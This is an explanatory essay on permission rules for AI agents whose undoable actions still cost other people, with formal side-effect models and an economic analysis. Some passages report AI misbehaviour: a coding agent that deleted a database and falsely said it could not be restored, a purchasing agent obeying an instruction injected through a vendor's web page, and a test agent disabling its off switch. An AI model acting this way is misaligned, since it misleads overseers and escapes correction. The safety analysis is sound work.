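# Permissions for AI agents whose reversible actions impose costs on other people

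## What a reversible action is, and how it can still cost other people

An AI agent is an AI system that uses tools to take actions such as editing files, sending messages, placing orders and moving appointments. It works on the authority of a *principal*, the person or organisation that gave it the task. An *operator*, the organisation that deploys it, decides what it may do without asking. Nobody can watch every step of a long task, so operators write *permission rules*, which let the agent take some actions alone and require a person's approval for others. Many of these rules depend on whether someone can undo the action. Undoing an action restores the record, but not the time other people spent reacting to the change. Those people often had no part in setting the agent to work.

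Suppose an agent manages a calendar for one person, its principal. It moves an eight-person meeting, then moves it back an hour later. In that hour, five attendees each spent eight minutes rearranging their day, and the principal lost two minutes. With these illustrative numbers, other people lost 40 minutes in total, 20 times as much as the principal. The calendar shows exactly what it did before the change, so it contains no record of the lost time.

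Products that do roughly this already exist. *Copilot can reschedule conflicting events in Outlook* (Foran, 2026) announced that Microsoft's assistant Copilot could move one-to-one meetings when a clash arises. Most of the benefits it lists go to the organiser, such as fewer double bookings and no manual rescheduling. According to Microsoft's support page, the other attendee gets an ordinary update message and does not learn that Copilot changed the time. Copilot stops managing a meeting once the organiser adds more people, so it would not move the eight-person meeting. Cronofy's *Reschedule meetings* describes a scheduling agent that moves group meetings at one person's request, after checking that everyone is free. A free slot is weak evidence that a move inconveniences no one, since people arrange travel or childcare around a meeting without putting those plans in the calendar.

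### Four claims inside one word

Someone who calls an action reversible may be claiming any of four things:

- the record can go back to its earlier state;
- the agent or its principal has the authority to put it back;
- nobody saw or acted on the change in the meantime;
- nothing is left over once the record is back.

If the principal organised the meeting, the claims about the record and the authority are true. The claims about other people's reactions and about leftover effects are false.

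*Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) defines exact restoration by three conditions. Someone must have recorded the prior state in full, the principal must already be able to write it back without another person's help, and no outside party must have seen, received or acted on the changed state. The paper notes that an audit log might meet the first condition but not the other two.

It can be hard to tell in the moment whether a record can be restored, and an agent's own report is poor evidence. In July 2025 a coding agent from the company Replit deleted a customer's database and told him that restoring it was impossible. The database could in fact be restored, and a Replit spokesperson told IT Brew for *How reversible is an agentic mistake?* that the agent had hallucinated its answer.

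Authority is separate from technical access. Shi and DiFranzo (2026), in *When Agents Act Unwatched*, point out that access to a shared calendar does not imply authority to cancel another person's meeting. The agent must also hold the authority to reverse an action itself, and be able to use it in time. *Foundations of a Time-Consistent Counterfactual Actuarial Runtime for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026), a proposal for insuring agents' actions, exempts a change only if the agent alone can reverse it freely and instantly, within agreed limits of time and cost. The right to undo an action can also expire. In an example from OpenAI's *Practices for Governing Agentic AI Systems*, a user wants ingredients for a Japanese cheesecake, the agent buys a plane ticket to Japan, and the user notices too late to get a refund.

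Whether anyone acted on the change depends more on how much time has passed than on which tool the agent used. In the first seconds after the agent moves the meeting, before any attendee has opened the notice, moving it back may restore everything. An hour later, the same command restores only the calendar. *L3M* (2026), which describes software for running agents, has a separate class, "agent-reversible", for actions where the software can restore the agent's own state although the world may already have seen the effect. If an action changes some state and sends notifications only incidentally, Waghmare and Sufi's specification instead classes it by whether the state is recoverable. Moving the meeting could then count as recoverable, because the assessment would leave out the notices that led to the 40 lost minutes. Waghmare and Sufi acknowledge that a reviewer who counts every notification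 may assign a stricter class.

"Reversible" in everyday use covers two kinds of action. An action is *restorable* if the principal alone can put the earlier state back exactly, before any outsider has seen or acted on the change. An action is *compensable* if it leaves an effect that nobody can erase but that a further action can make good at a bounded, known cost, as when a shop refunds an order less a fixed fee. *Revisable by Design* (2026) draws a similar formal distinction between actions that have an exact inverse and actions whose compensation has a non-zero cost by definition. How an action is classified depends on how much of the world the model includes. If the model includes only the calendar, moving a meeting has an exact inverse and no unavoidable cost. If it also includes the attendees, the move has no exact inverse, and the principal may have no way to compensate them either.

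### What an undo leaves behind

*Residue* is whatever remains after an undo. It comes in several kinds, and they land on different people.

| Residue | In the meeting example | Who tends to bear it |
|---|---|---|
| Attention | Attendees read two notices and work out what each one changes | Colleagues; strangers, where the agent contacts outsiders |
| Displaced work | Someone gives up an hour of planned work to fit the new time | Colleagues, and whoever was waiting for that work |
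| Delay | A decision due at the meeting waits while people sort out the time | Colleagues; strangers further back in a queue |
| Disclosure | The notice mentions the principal's medical appointment | The user, or whoever the information concerns |
| Risk during the interval | An attendee books a train for the wrong hour | Anyone who relied on the temporary state |
| Labour of the undo | Someone spots the mistake, reverses it and answers questions | The user, the operator's staff, and attendees who must rearrange again |

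Most of these are *external costs*, which fall on an *affected party* (anyone who bears a consequence of the action without having authorised it) and not on the principal. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) calls this the "externality of action". Its example is an order that changes a vendor's book, a rival's revenue and a manufacturer's cash, none of whom was a party to the delegation behind it. The usual remedies are liability and regulation, but liability works only if the injured person can trace the harm to an actor. Copilot's update message makes that harder because it looks ordinary, so an attendee who receives it may blame the organiser or just absorb the cost.

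Which costs count as external also depends on who the principal is. If the principal is the employee whose calendar it is, 40 of the 42 minutes are external, because they are other people's time. If the principal is a company that employs all eight attendees, it pays wages for all 42 minutes, so it has a reason to care about them that the employee lacks. The affected colleagues still did not agree to anything. If a client or a member of the public is among the attendees, part of the cost falls outside the company.

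A reversible action's effects on strangers are the easiest to overlook. *Characterizing Agentic Flooding of Government Services* (2026) argues that agents could make requests to public offices so easy to make that demand outgrows services built for a limited volume. The argument concerns requests in general, but it extends naturally to those an agent later withdraws. By then an official may have opened the file, and the people behind it in the queue have waited. The agent's principal sees only a form submitted and cancelled with almost no effort.

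Small effects that remain after an undo add up when an agent repeats a mistake. A clerk who misreads one page makes one bad order, but the agent in the example from *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* makes every order that page influences until someone corrects the page or stops the agent. Each order may be equally easy to undo. If the calendar agent repeated its mistake across fifty such meetings, it would take up more than 33 hours of other people's time, based on the illustrative figures.

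Undoing an action can do new damage. Waghmare and Sufi describe an agent that edits a private file and then restores it from a saved copy. If a colleague has worked on the file in the meantime, restoring it erases that work. Similarly, moving the meeting back creates a new clash for an attendee who gave the original slot to a client during the hour.

Someone also has to notice that an action needs undoing. CJ Combs, a consultant who spoke to IT Brew, set up a second agent for a cleaning company to hold new records in a temporary buffer, so that an employee who gets a notification can reverse a bad overwrite. This seems a sensible precaution, but it depends partly on the employee's attention. People outside the company usually get no such notification. Shi and DiFranzo examined 63 public papers and documents about agent systems and found effects on third parties clearly visible in 30, but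 a clear route for challenging an action in only one. They chose the sample for its detail, and a single researcher did the primary coding. The systems may also have undisclosed controls, so the count is better evidence of what developers document than of what they build.

### What a permission rule can decide

A permission rule can do one of five things. It can let the agent act freely, let it act and notify someone (in the meeting example, usually the principal), let it act within an *action budget*, require it to ask first, or forbid it to act. An action budget caps how many actions the agent may take, or how much cost it may incur, before it must ask. Waghmare and Sufi's suggested defaults cover much the same range, from allowing autonomous action when nothing changes to forbidding it when the effect is irreversible. AWS's *AGENTREL02-BP05 Establish tiered human oversight and approval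 workflows*, guidance from Amazon's cloud business, has three tiers (autonomous, notify, and approve) and puts "low-risk and reversible" actions in the autonomous tier.

Designers disagree about whether an agent should ask for confirmation before changing a calendar event. AgenticPal, a small calendar-agent project, asks before it deletes an event but updates events at once, on the grounds that an update loses no data. It would move the meeting without telling its principal. Nash's *Guardrails & confirmations*, which covers a delivery-management agent, groups rescheduling with refunds and cancellations as actions that need confirmation. Combs added a confirmation step to a sales team's scheduling agent because it might book the wrong person. Copilot moves the one-to-one meeting and notifies the organiser, but it stops after five automatic moves, in effect a small action budget. Nash's rule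 depends partly on whether an action reaches a customer, which is closer to what matters for the attendees than whether data is lost.

Asking first normally means an *approval prompt*, which asks a person to allow one proposed action before it runs. In Claude Code, a coding agent, the prompt that Anthropic documents shows the command and lets the user accept it, accept it and stop being asked about that command, switch to automatic review, or refuse. The principal, or someone on the principal's side, answers the prompt. In the meeting example, that person has two of the 42 minutes at stake. *Escalation*, passing a decision to someone with more authority, more knowledge or more at stake, could in principle bring in the attendees, but asking all of them might take as much of their time as the move would.

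Prompts use up attention too. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (2026) treats the attention of the people who oversee agents as a shared, scarce resource. People who see many prompts tend to start approving them without reading them, which is called *approval fatigue*. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes this problem and reports that users accept 93% of prompts. That figure alone does not show inattention, since most of the proposed actions may have been fine, but it suggests that many interruptions achieved little.

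### Why "can it be undone?" became the test

Operators needed a way to cut the number of prompts, and reversibility was a familiar one because management writing had already made it popular. In a letter covered by the Los Angeles Times in *Amazon CEO Jeff Bezos shares thoughts on corporate culture, decision-making and failure* (2016), Jeff Bezos, then Amazon's chief executive, distinguished "one-way doors", decisions nearly impossible to reverse, from other decisions. In the following year's letter, Amazon's *Jeff, what does Day 2 look like?*, he recommended a light process for "two-way doors" and asked, "so what if you're wrong?" That is often a fair question for a company reconsidering its own plans, because the company bears much of the burden of changing course, but an agent's principal may bear very little of the burden of reversing what the agent did.

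Software gave the idea a technical basis, because programmers keep their files under version control, which stores earlier versions. Claude Code's automatic mode lets edits inside a project run unchecked because people can review them in version control. Cloudscape, a set of interface design guidelines, recommends simple authorisation for reversible actions and an extra confirmation for permanent ones. The test is also easy to apply. *POLAR* (2026) includes, as a baseline, an AI critic that reads a proposed tool call and must reply with one word, REVERSIBLE or IRREVERSIBLE. The critic's prompt covers compensation as well as undoing, but it does not address who would do the compensating or who would be worse off in the meantime.

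Checking whether an action can be undone is a sensible guard against permanent loss, and worth keeping. An agent that may rearrange files but not destroy them can do only limited damage to its principal. The check becomes a problem when it is also used to judge harm to everyone else. Some designers have recognized this. Anthropic's default block rules have a separate group for actions that bypass review or affect others, such as modifying shared resources or jobs the agent did not create. *Authorization you build*, a UT Austin lecture, divides reversible actions into local ones, which run automatically, and shared ones, which require a notification. Mistral warns users of its agent that once an action has reached an external system, they should "consider it as done", even if they press stop.

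### Pull requests

Much of the evidence on reversible agent actions comes from software projects, particularly from *pull requests*, which are proposals to merge a change into a project's code. On GitHub, the largest site for such work, reviewers see a description and discussion, the history of the change, automated test results, and a line-by-line comparison of old and new code (GitHub documentation, *Pull requests*). In many open-source projects, anyone who can read the code may copy it, change the copy and propose the result. The maintainers, who are often volunteers, then have to decide whether to accept it.

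A pull request is easy to withdraw. According to GitHub's *Incorporating changes from a pull request*, it can be closed without being merged, which leaves the main code unchanged. But a maintainer who spent half an hour reading it does not get that time back. Shi and DiFranzo make the same point about merged changes that are later reverted, since reviewers have already spent time on them and downstream automated processes have already run.

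GitHub also lets an author open a pull request as a draft. Nobody can merge a draft, and it does not automatically request a review from the people responsible for the code. The UT Austin lecture uses the draft pull request as its example of a shared reversible action, one the agent may take if it notifies someone. Marking the draft as ready for review sends those requests. The author can turn it back into a draft at any time, but a reviewer may already have started reading.

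## Formal models of side effects, and what they say about actions that are undone

Planning researchers had a definition of a reversible action long before operators began using the idea to decide when an agent must ask. Classical planning is the branch of AI that searches for a sequence of actions leading from one state of the world to another. In this field, an action is reversible if some sequence of further actions restores the initial state. Write δ(s, a) for the state that follows when an agent takes action a in state s. The action is reversible in s if there are further actions a₁ to aₖ such that

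δ(s, a, a₁, …, aₖ) = s

*POLAR* starts from this definition in its runtime search for inverse actions. The definition sets no limit on k, so an undo that takes a thousand steps counts as much as one that takes a single step. It also comes from classical planning, which normally excludes other actors and outside events, as Klassen, McIlraith and colleagues (2022) point out in *Planning to Avoid Side Effects*. Restoring the state then restores everything, because nobody else was there to react. People do react to changes in a shared calendar, and the definition doesn't count the 40 minutes that the attendees lost.

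### Learning to go back

In reinforcement learning, an agent learns from trial and error which actions earn it reward. Robots that learn this way often need a person to put the equipment back after each attempt. Eysenbach, Gu and colleagues (2017), in *Leave no Trace*, trained two policies side by side to reduce that work (a policy is a rule for choosing an action in each state). The forward policy attempts the task, and the reset policy tries to return to the starting conditions. The robot may take action a in state s only if

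Q-reset(s, a) > Q-min

Q-reset is the reset policy's expected reward if the robot takes the action, and Q-min is a threshold the designer chooses. If a successful reset earns 1 and a failed one earns 0, Q-reset is the probability that the reset will succeed. When Q-reset is below Q-min, the reset policy takes over before the robot takes the action.

In a small gridworld (a simulated world of square cells), raising the threshold from 0 to 0.4 cut the number of manual resets by 78% without adding to the steps needed to solve the task. In a simulated pushing task, the method eventually earned the same reward as ordinary training with half the manual resets. In a task where a running robot could fall off a cliff, it needed about a tenth as many. The method therefore reduces the labour of undoing actions, but that labour falls on the robot's own operator. Q-reset doesn't account for people who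 pass by between the action and the reset.

### Putting a price on side effects

Another approach lets the agent act but charges it for disturbing things. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, wanted an agent that would walk around a vase on its route but would still break eggs to make an omelette. They replaced the task reward at each step with

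r(s, a) − β · d(s′; b)

Here r(s, a) is the task reward for taking action a in state s, s′ is the resulting state, and b is a *baseline*, the state s′ is compared with. The function d measures how far s′ departs from b, and β is the weight on d.

Their measure, *relative reachability*, starts from how easily the agent can get from one state x to another state y:

R(x; y) = max E[gᴺ]

N is the number of steps the journey takes, g is a discount factor between 0 and 1, E is the expected value, and the maximum is over all the policies the agent could follow. The penalty is then the average loss of reachability across all n states:

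d(s′; b) = (1/n) · Σₓ max(R(b; x) − R(s′; x), 0)

An older measure depended only on whether the agent could return to the baseline, so the penalty for breaking a hundred vases was no larger than for breaking one. Averaging over all states fixes that. The choice of g matters more for reversible actions. If g is exactly 1, the number of steps needed to reach a state makes no difference, and the agent receives no penalty for any change it can reverse. If g is a little below 1, a reversible change carries a small penalty because some states now take more steps to reach.

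*Attainable utility preservation* replaces states with goals. Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, were concerned that designers often specify the wrong reward and notice only later. An agent that keeps many different goals within reach has probably kept the right one within reach too. They gave the agent a set of auxiliary reward functions and defined

penalty(s, a) = Σᵢ |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, ∅)|

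Qᵢ(s, a) is the total future reward, discounted for delay, that the agent could earn under auxiliary reward i after taking action a, and ∅ means doing nothing. The agent's reward becomes R(s, a) − λ · penalty(s, a) / scale(s), where R is the task reward and λ sets the weight of the penalty. The penalty is divided by scale(s), the sum of the values Qᵢ(s, ∅), so that the units of the auxiliary rewards do not matter.

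The auxiliary rewards can be random, and as few as five produced cautious behaviour in the tests. The penalty covers gains in ability as well as losses, because an agent that disables its own off switch gains ability. A variant that penalised only losses disabled the switch. This method protects the options of the agent and, through it, of the designer who may want to correct it.

### The baseline problem and offsetting

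Both penalties need a baseline, and the obvious choices produce odd behaviour. One is the agent's starting state. Krakovna and colleagues tested this baseline in a simulated sushi restaurant, where a conveyor belt carries a dish to a hungry customer. Once the customer has eaten, the agent can't return to the starting state, so it took the dish off the belt to stop the customer from eating it.

A second candidate is the state the world would be in if the agent had never acted. This removes the reason to interfere with the customer but leads to *offsetting*, in which an agent lowers its penalty by cancelling an effect it should have left in place. In the test for offsetting, a vase moves along a belt and will break at the end, and the agent earns a reward for taking it off. The vase would have broken without the agent, so it counts as a deviation for as long as it stays intact. The agent took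 the vase off, collected the reward, and then undid its action by putting the vase back on the belt to break.

The *stepwise inaction* baseline compares each action with doing nothing at that one step. The agent receives a penalty for each change only once, when it makes the change, so it has no continuing penalty to escape. To catch delayed effects, the method also simulates what would follow the action and what would follow doing nothing, assuming the agent does nothing more in either case. Relative reachability and attainable utility both performed well with this baseline in the vase, sushi and box-pushing tests. However, doing nothing is not always a neutral comparison. Krakovna and colleagues observe that if the agent is driving on a winding road, doing nothing causes a crash, so spilling coffee in the car incurs no penalty.

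Undiscounted relative reachability (g = 1) also avoided offsetting in the vase test, even with the inaction baseline, because it doesn't penalize reversible actions such as taking the vase off the belt. The researchers conclude that a penalty meant to cover reversible changes needs the stepwise baseline. They tuned β separately for every penalty and test, and they present the gridworlds as a proof of concept, so the results are good evidence about the incentives a formula creates but weak evidence about how it would perform in a busier environment.

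### A gate in a corridor

Suppose a cleaning robot controls a gate in a corridor, and a courier robot is waiting to pass. At each step the cleaner opens the gate, shuts it or does nothing, and the courier then goes through if the gate is open. The cleaner shuts the gate at step 1 and opens it at step 6. The courier therefore passes at step 6 instead of step 1, losing five steps.

First, suppose the penalty's model of the world contains only the gate, so it has two states, open and shut. The gate ends up open, as it would have if the cleaner had done nothing, so a penalty on the final state is zero for any value of g.

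Now suppose the penalty applies at every step, with g = 0.99. While the gate is shut, the open state is one step away, so its reachability is 0.99 instead of 1. The shut state is easier to reach, but the formula counts only losses, so the penalty is (1 − 0.99)/2 = 0.005. Under the inaction baseline, the cleaner incurs this penalty five times. Under the stepwise baseline, it incurs 0.005 for shutting the gate, nothing while it waits (doing nothing is the baseline), and another 0.005 for opening the gate, since the shut state is then one step further away.

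| Relative reachability penalty, before multiplying by β | Gate shut for 5 steps | Gate shut for 500 steps |
|---|---|---|
| Final state only | 0 | 0 |
| Every step, any of these baselines, g = 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Every step, inaction baseline, g = 0.99 | 0.025 | 2.5 |
| Every step, stepwise baseline, g = 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Steps the courier lost | 5 | 500 |

Unlike the penalty on the final state, the stepwise penalty does apply to a reversible action. But it is the same whether the blockage lasts 5 steps or 500, and half of it is for clearing the corridor. With the inaction baseline, the penalty grows with the length of the blockage, which gives the cleaner a reason to reopen the gate but also brings back offsetting. Attainable utility preservation works like the stepwise penalty here. Suppose there is one auxiliary reward of 1 for each step that begins with the gate open, and future rewards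 are discounted by a factor γ per step. The unscaled penalty is then γ for shutting the gate, γ for opening it, and zero for every step of waiting.

The figures in the first four rows measure how quickly the cleaner can change the gate, so they would be the same whether no couriers or fifty were queuing.

Adding the courier to the model makes the result worse. The model now has four states, since the gate may be open or shut and the courier waiting or through. Shutting the gate still carries a stepwise penalty of about 0.005. Opening it carries a penalty of 0.25, because once the courier has gone through, the cleaner can never again reach the state with the courier waiting behind a shut gate, which is one of the four. The penalty for releasing the courier is therefore fifty times the penalty for blocking it, and if g = 1, only the release carries a penalty. Krakovna and colleagues suggest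 weighting each state by how much people value being able to reach it. This could remove the result, but someone would first have to know what the courier wants.

### Rewards that count other agents

Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues (2021), in *Be Considerate*, took up that problem directly. They quote an earlier remark by Amodei and colleagues that avoiding side effects is a proxy for avoiding "negative externalities", economists' term for external costs. Their agent gets the usual reward for its own task and, when it finishes, a further amount for the position in which it leaves others:

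α₁ · r₁(s, a, s′) + γ · α₂ · Σ P(V) · V(s′)

The first term is the agent's own reward r₁ for the last step. V(s′) is the future reward that another agent can expect if the first agent stops in state s′, and P(V) is the probability that V describes that other agent correctly. The *caring coefficients* α₁ and α₂ set the weights on the agent's own interests and on everyone else's, respectively, and γ is again a discount factor. Designers can replace the average over V with the worst case, or they can remove any bonus for helping by counting only losses relative to the initial state.

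This version also gives zero for the corridor, because it assumes that others act only after the first agent has finished, and by then the gate is open. The same is true of a variant that rewards the agent according to how many of their skills or tasks other people could begin from the final state, restated in *Being Considerate as a Pathway Towards Pluralistic Alignment for Agentic AI* (Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues, 2024).

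*Be Considerate* has another formula, for agents that act at the same time, and it does capture the courier's loss. At every step the agent receives

α₁ · r₁(s, a, s′) + Σᵢ αᵢ · Σⱼ P(rᵢⱼ) · rᵢⱼ(s, a, s′)

where rᵢⱼ is one possible reward function for agent i, P(rᵢⱼ) is its probability, and αᵢ is the weight on that agent. If the courier loses 1 for every step it waits and its weight is 1, shutting the gate costs the cleaner 5. With nobody waiting, it costs nothing. With fifty couriers who could all have passed at once, it costs 250.

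An experiment with this formula resembles the corridor case. Two agents in a gridworld each need the only key to a workshop, and each loses 1 point per step. The first agent learns while the second follows a fixed routine.

| Weight on the second agent | What the first agent does | First agent's reward | Second agent's reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below about 0.011 | Leaves with the key | −24 | −123 |
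| Between about 0.011 and 1 | Uses the key first, then returns it | −25 | −33 |
| Above 1 | Lets the second agent use the key first | −33 | −25 |

Returning the key leaves the first agent 1 worse off and the second agent 90 better off, so it becomes worthwhile as soon as the weight exceeds 1/90. The middle row is the most relevant to actions that are undone. The first agent puts the key back, but the second agent still ends up 8 worse off than if it had gone first, because it had to wait. The total is −58 in both of the last two rows, and the weight only determines which agent has to wait.

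Weights can also shift a loss onto someone else. In another of the paper's examples, the shortest path to an exit crosses a garden whose owner loses 20 if anyone walks through it. With a weight of 1 on the owner, the agent goes around. With a weight of 10, it spends 50 on a fence that forces a third agent to take the longer path.

### Plans and beliefs that an undo does not restore

Klassen, McIlraith and colleagues distinguish two kinds of side effect in their planning paper. A *goal side effect* occurs when an agent's plan makes another agent's goal unreachable. A *policy side effect* occurs when the plan stops another agent from reaching its goal the way it was going to, even if another way exists. Their stated reason for tracking policy side effects is to save others the effort of replanning.

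The paper's example is a robot truck that leaks oil on every cell it crosses, and animals cannot enter oily cells. If the truck drives straight to its factory, it blocks all three of the goals that a beaver and a raccoon might have. The truck can clean at most three cells. After the best possible clean-up, one goal is still out of reach, and the raccoon can reach its fountain only by a different path, so two of the animals' three original plans no longer work. A score that counted only blocked goals would miss the raccoon's detour. The method converts side effects into costs in an ordinary planning problem, so existing planning software can search for the least disruptive plan. But like the first formula in *Be Considerate*, it assumes that others act only after the agent has finished, so both of its scores for the reopened gate are zero.

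An action that is undone can also leave people's beliefs changed. *Epistemic Side Effects* (Klassen, Alamdari and McIlraith, 2023) extends the considerate reward to people who cannot see everything that has happened. It replaces V(s) with V(h, s), where s is the state of the world and h is the history of what the person has observed. In the calendar example, moving the meeting back restores s, but each attendee's h now contains one or two notices. Someone who read the first and missed the second may turn up at the wrong time, although the calendar is correct.

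They tested the idea in a simulated kitchen, where a robot cooks and leaves before a person comes in. The person cannot see into closed cupboards.

- A robot with no considerate reward put all the utensils and dishes in the nearest cupboard. This cost a person looking for dishes 7 extra steps, and a person who would check only one cupboard never finished.
- A considerate robot put each item back where the person expected it, at a cost of 4 to itself and none to the person.
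- A robot that wrongly assumed the person could see everything chose a more convenient cupboard, which cost a person looking for utensils an extra step.
- In another test, that robot and the inconsiderate one both knocked over a wet-floor sign, and the person slipped and lost 10. The considerate robot went around the sign, at a cost of 2.

Putting the dishes back exactly where they had been worked well because the person had seen none of the robot's moves. The tests do not cover someone who walks in halfway through, sees the dishes in the wrong cupboard and makes plans based on that. The reward also penalizes a false belief only if it lowers the person's expected reward.

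### What the models assume, and whether they reach language-model agents

All of these considerate models need information about other people that an operator will often lack. Alamdari and colleagues need a list of what each person might want, with a probability for each possibility. They suggest compiling it by watching the environment, running simulations or crowdsourcing, but say they have not solved the problem of obtaining a realistic list. In the kitchen experiments, Klassen and colleagues wrote the possible human policies by hand. Alamdari and colleagues also assume that other agents follow fixed policies, whereas people adapt to an agent that keeps moving their meetings. Different people's rewards may be on different scales, and no formula determines how they should be compared.

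*Towards Empathic Deep Q-Learning* (Bussmann, Heinerman and Lehman, 2019) describes an agent that estimates others' rewards by projecting its own onto them, instead of assuming that their rewards are known. This helps when the agent's rewards are similar to theirs. But a cleaner that loses nothing by waiting would estimate that the courier loses nothing either.

The final-state version of the considerate reward can also give an agent a reason never to finish, because the penalty for its effect on others applies only at the end. Alamdari and colleagues prove that the best policy finishes if every step has a negative reward, future rewards are not discounted, and finishing is always possible. This guarantee does not apply to an agent that receives positive reward for continuing to work.

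Recent work draws more clearly on the research into reversibility than on the research into considerate agents. *POLAR*, which tests language-model agents, cites both the planning definition and learned resets as its foundations. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) applies attainable utility preservation to the oversight of AI systems, again measuring the agent's own ability to pursue a set of goals. The 2024 paper by Alamdari and colleagues applies the considerate model to "agentic AI" in its argument, but it uses the 2021 formulas and adds no new experiment. *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism* (2025) cites the work on epistemic side effects in proposing agents with "considerate self-imagination". It is unclear whether anyone has tested a considerate reward on a language-model agent.

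The transfer is hard for practical reasons. Exact relative reachability compares every pair of states, which Krakovna and colleagues call intractable beyond gridworlds, and an office has no list of states to compare. The considerate rewards shape an agent during training, but an operator usually deploys a model that someone else has trained. An operator could still use the simultaneous formula outside the model, in a permission rule that roughly estimates how many people will see a change before the agent could reverse it and how much time each would lose. For the gate, that estimate needs only the length of the queue and the number of steps.

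## The economics of costs passed to others, and when an agent should ask first

If an operator estimated how much time other people lose and made its agent ask more often as a result, it would be using its principal's time to save other people's. Economic theory explains why an operator has little reason to do that unprompted.

Suppose again that moving the eight-person meeting takes 2 minutes of the principal's time and 8 minutes from each of five other attendees, who lose 40 minutes between them. The principal gains whenever the move is worth more than 2 minutes to them, but the group gains overall only if it is worth more than 42. A move worth 10 minutes to the principal will therefore go ahead and leave the group 32 minutes worse off. This can happen without anyone being careless, because the principal's calculation leaves out the other 40 minutes.

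### Charges, liability, bargaining and rules

Economists have four standard remedies for external costs. A *charge* makes whoever causes the cost pay for it. If the principal had to pay the equivalent of 40 minutes for each move, they would make only the moves worth more than 42 minutes. Faivre and Cen (2026), in *Taxing Artificial Intelligence*, support taxes of this kind on some AI activities but warn that the activity must be measurable, that the tax may burden the wrong people, and that the activity may move to where the tax is lower.

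In one of their examples, electricity companies build capacity for data centres that may never use it, and other customers can end up paying for it. In Ohio, large data centres must now pay for at least 85% of their contracted capacity for up to 12 years, even if they use less. An agent that books a slot and then cancels it also makes other people prepare for demand that never arrives. But an electricity company knows how much capacity it has set aside, while nobody measures how much of the attendees' time is taken up.

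*Liability* makes whoever caused the harm pay for it afterwards. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* takes the standard view that liability should fall on whoever can reduce the expected harm most cheaply. If several parties could each reduce it, any that escapes liability will do too little. An agent's mistake may involve the company that trained the model, the developer who built the agent, the operator who set its permissions and the supplier of a misleading document. Liability also fails to cover small losses, because nobody goes to court over eight lost minutes, even when the cause is obvious.

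*Bargaining* leaves the matter to the people concerned. The economist Ronald Coase argued in 1960 that if negotiating cost nothing and everyone's rights were clear, people would agree on whatever was best for them jointly. The attendees could pay the principal to leave the meeting alone, for example, or the principal could pay them to accept the change. Reaching that agreement would take each of them more than eight minutes, so they won't bargain over a single meeting. Two companies whose agents deal with each other every day might negotiate an agreement.

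*Rules* require or forbid actions in advance, so nobody has to set a price in each case, but they also block some worthwhile actions. A permission rule is one example. The operator writes it, and the people who bear the external costs usually have no say in it.

### What agents change

Someone who moves a meeting by hand might spend ten minutes checking calendars and writing messages, so they do not make moves that are worth less than that to them. If an agent cuts the effort to two minutes, they also start making moves worth only three or four minutes. Each move still takes 40 minutes of the attendees' time. The extra actions that agents make possible are therefore often the ones worth least to the principal.

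An agent can also repeat one error many times before anyone stops it. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* expresses this as a product:

expected harm = P(failure) × exposure × action authority × propagation

Exposure is the value at risk, action authority is how much the agent may change without a person involved, and propagation is the number of further steps before someone catches the failure. The book's "externality of action" is their product, summed over every party the action reaches. The book presents the formula as a way of thinking and gives no measured values.

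The book's main example is a purchasing agent that may place orders of up to 50,000 rupees. A vendor's web page contains an instruction to treat a rival's quotes as unavailable. The agent complies and pays 20% above the market price on forty orders before the monthly review. If every order was at the limit, the buyer overpaid by about 333,000 rupees, and the rival may have lost up to 1.67 million rupees in sales. Part of the rival's loss is the other vendor's gain, so adding up only the losses overstates the harm. The book accepts that a complete account would subtract benefits to outsiders. The attendees' loss of 40 minutes is different because nobody gains that time.

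The operator controls two of the four factors, action authority and propagation. If the forty orders were spread evenly over the month, a daily review that caught the error would have stopped the agent after one or two orders. That would have reduced everyone's losses even if the agent were no more accurate.

### Reviewers' attention as a commons

Sometimes the cost falls on a shared pool of attention rather than on identifiable people. *AI Slop and the Software Commons* (Baltes, Cheong and Treude, 2026) argues that software reviewers' time is such a pool, and that careless AI-generated contributions ("slop") are exhausting it. The paper builds on Garrett Hardin's example of a shared pasture. A herder who adds an animal keeps the whole gain, while all the herders share the damage to the grass, so each keeps adding animals until the pasture fails. Similarly, someone who submits an AI-generated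 pull request gets the benefit, while the project's reviewers have to check it, which leaves them less time for everyone else's contributions.

Baltes and colleagues point out that total review time grows with the number of contributions as long as a person has to check any part of each one, and that producing more takes little effort. Better models may still reduce the work of checking each contribution. Their evidence of strain comes from 1,154 posts in online discussions where developers used the phrase "AI slop", so it over-represents people who were already annoyed. *An Empirical Study of Maintainer-Identified AI Slop Pull Requests* (Raskin, Devroey and Vanderose, 2026) found a similar trend in project records. It counted 335 flagged pull requests opened in July 2026, up from 62 in January, though only 76 of the 10,000 projects searched had flagged any.

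Elinor Ostrom documented communities that sustained shared resources, such as pastures, through rules they set for themselves, and Baltes and colleagues adapt her principles to software. A project would decide what evidence a contribution must include before anyone reviews it, and demand more evidence when reviewers are short of time. It would also limit how many pull requests people who repeatedly break the rules can have open. Contributors and reviewers would agree on the requirements together, so reviewers would have a say in how their attention is used, which an operator's permission rule does not give them.

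### When asking first is worth it

An approval prompt can catch an agent's mistake before other people pay for it. Whether the prompt is worth its cost depends on five quantities:

- p, the probability that the action is wrong;
- d, the chance that the approver catches a wrong action;
- Lo, the loss to the principal if a wrong action goes ahead;
- Lx, the loss to everyone else;
- c, the cost of the prompt, mainly the approver's time.

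If the agent acts without asking, the expected loss is p(Lo + Lx). If it asks, the approver spends c and misses a fraction 1 − d of the errors, so the expected loss is c + p(1 − d)(Lo + Lx). Asking gives the smaller total when

p · d · (Lo + Lx) > c

For the calendar agent, suppose that one move in 20 is wrong (p = 0.05) and a prompt takes 15 seconds (c = 0.25 minutes). The losses are still Lo = 2 and Lx = 40.

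| Chance that the approver catches an error | Minutes saved per prompt, counting everyone | Minutes saved per prompt, counting only the principal | Cost of the prompt in minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.10 | 0.10 | 0.25 |
| 0.5 | 1.05 | 0.05 | 0.25 |
| 0.136 | 0.29 | 0.01 | 0.25 |

With d = 0.5, asking is clearly worthwhile if everyone's time counts. Over 100 moves, the prompts take 25 minutes of the principal's time and save other people 100 minutes. They save the principal only 5 minutes, so a principal who considers only their own time should switch them off. That would be true even if the principal caught every error.

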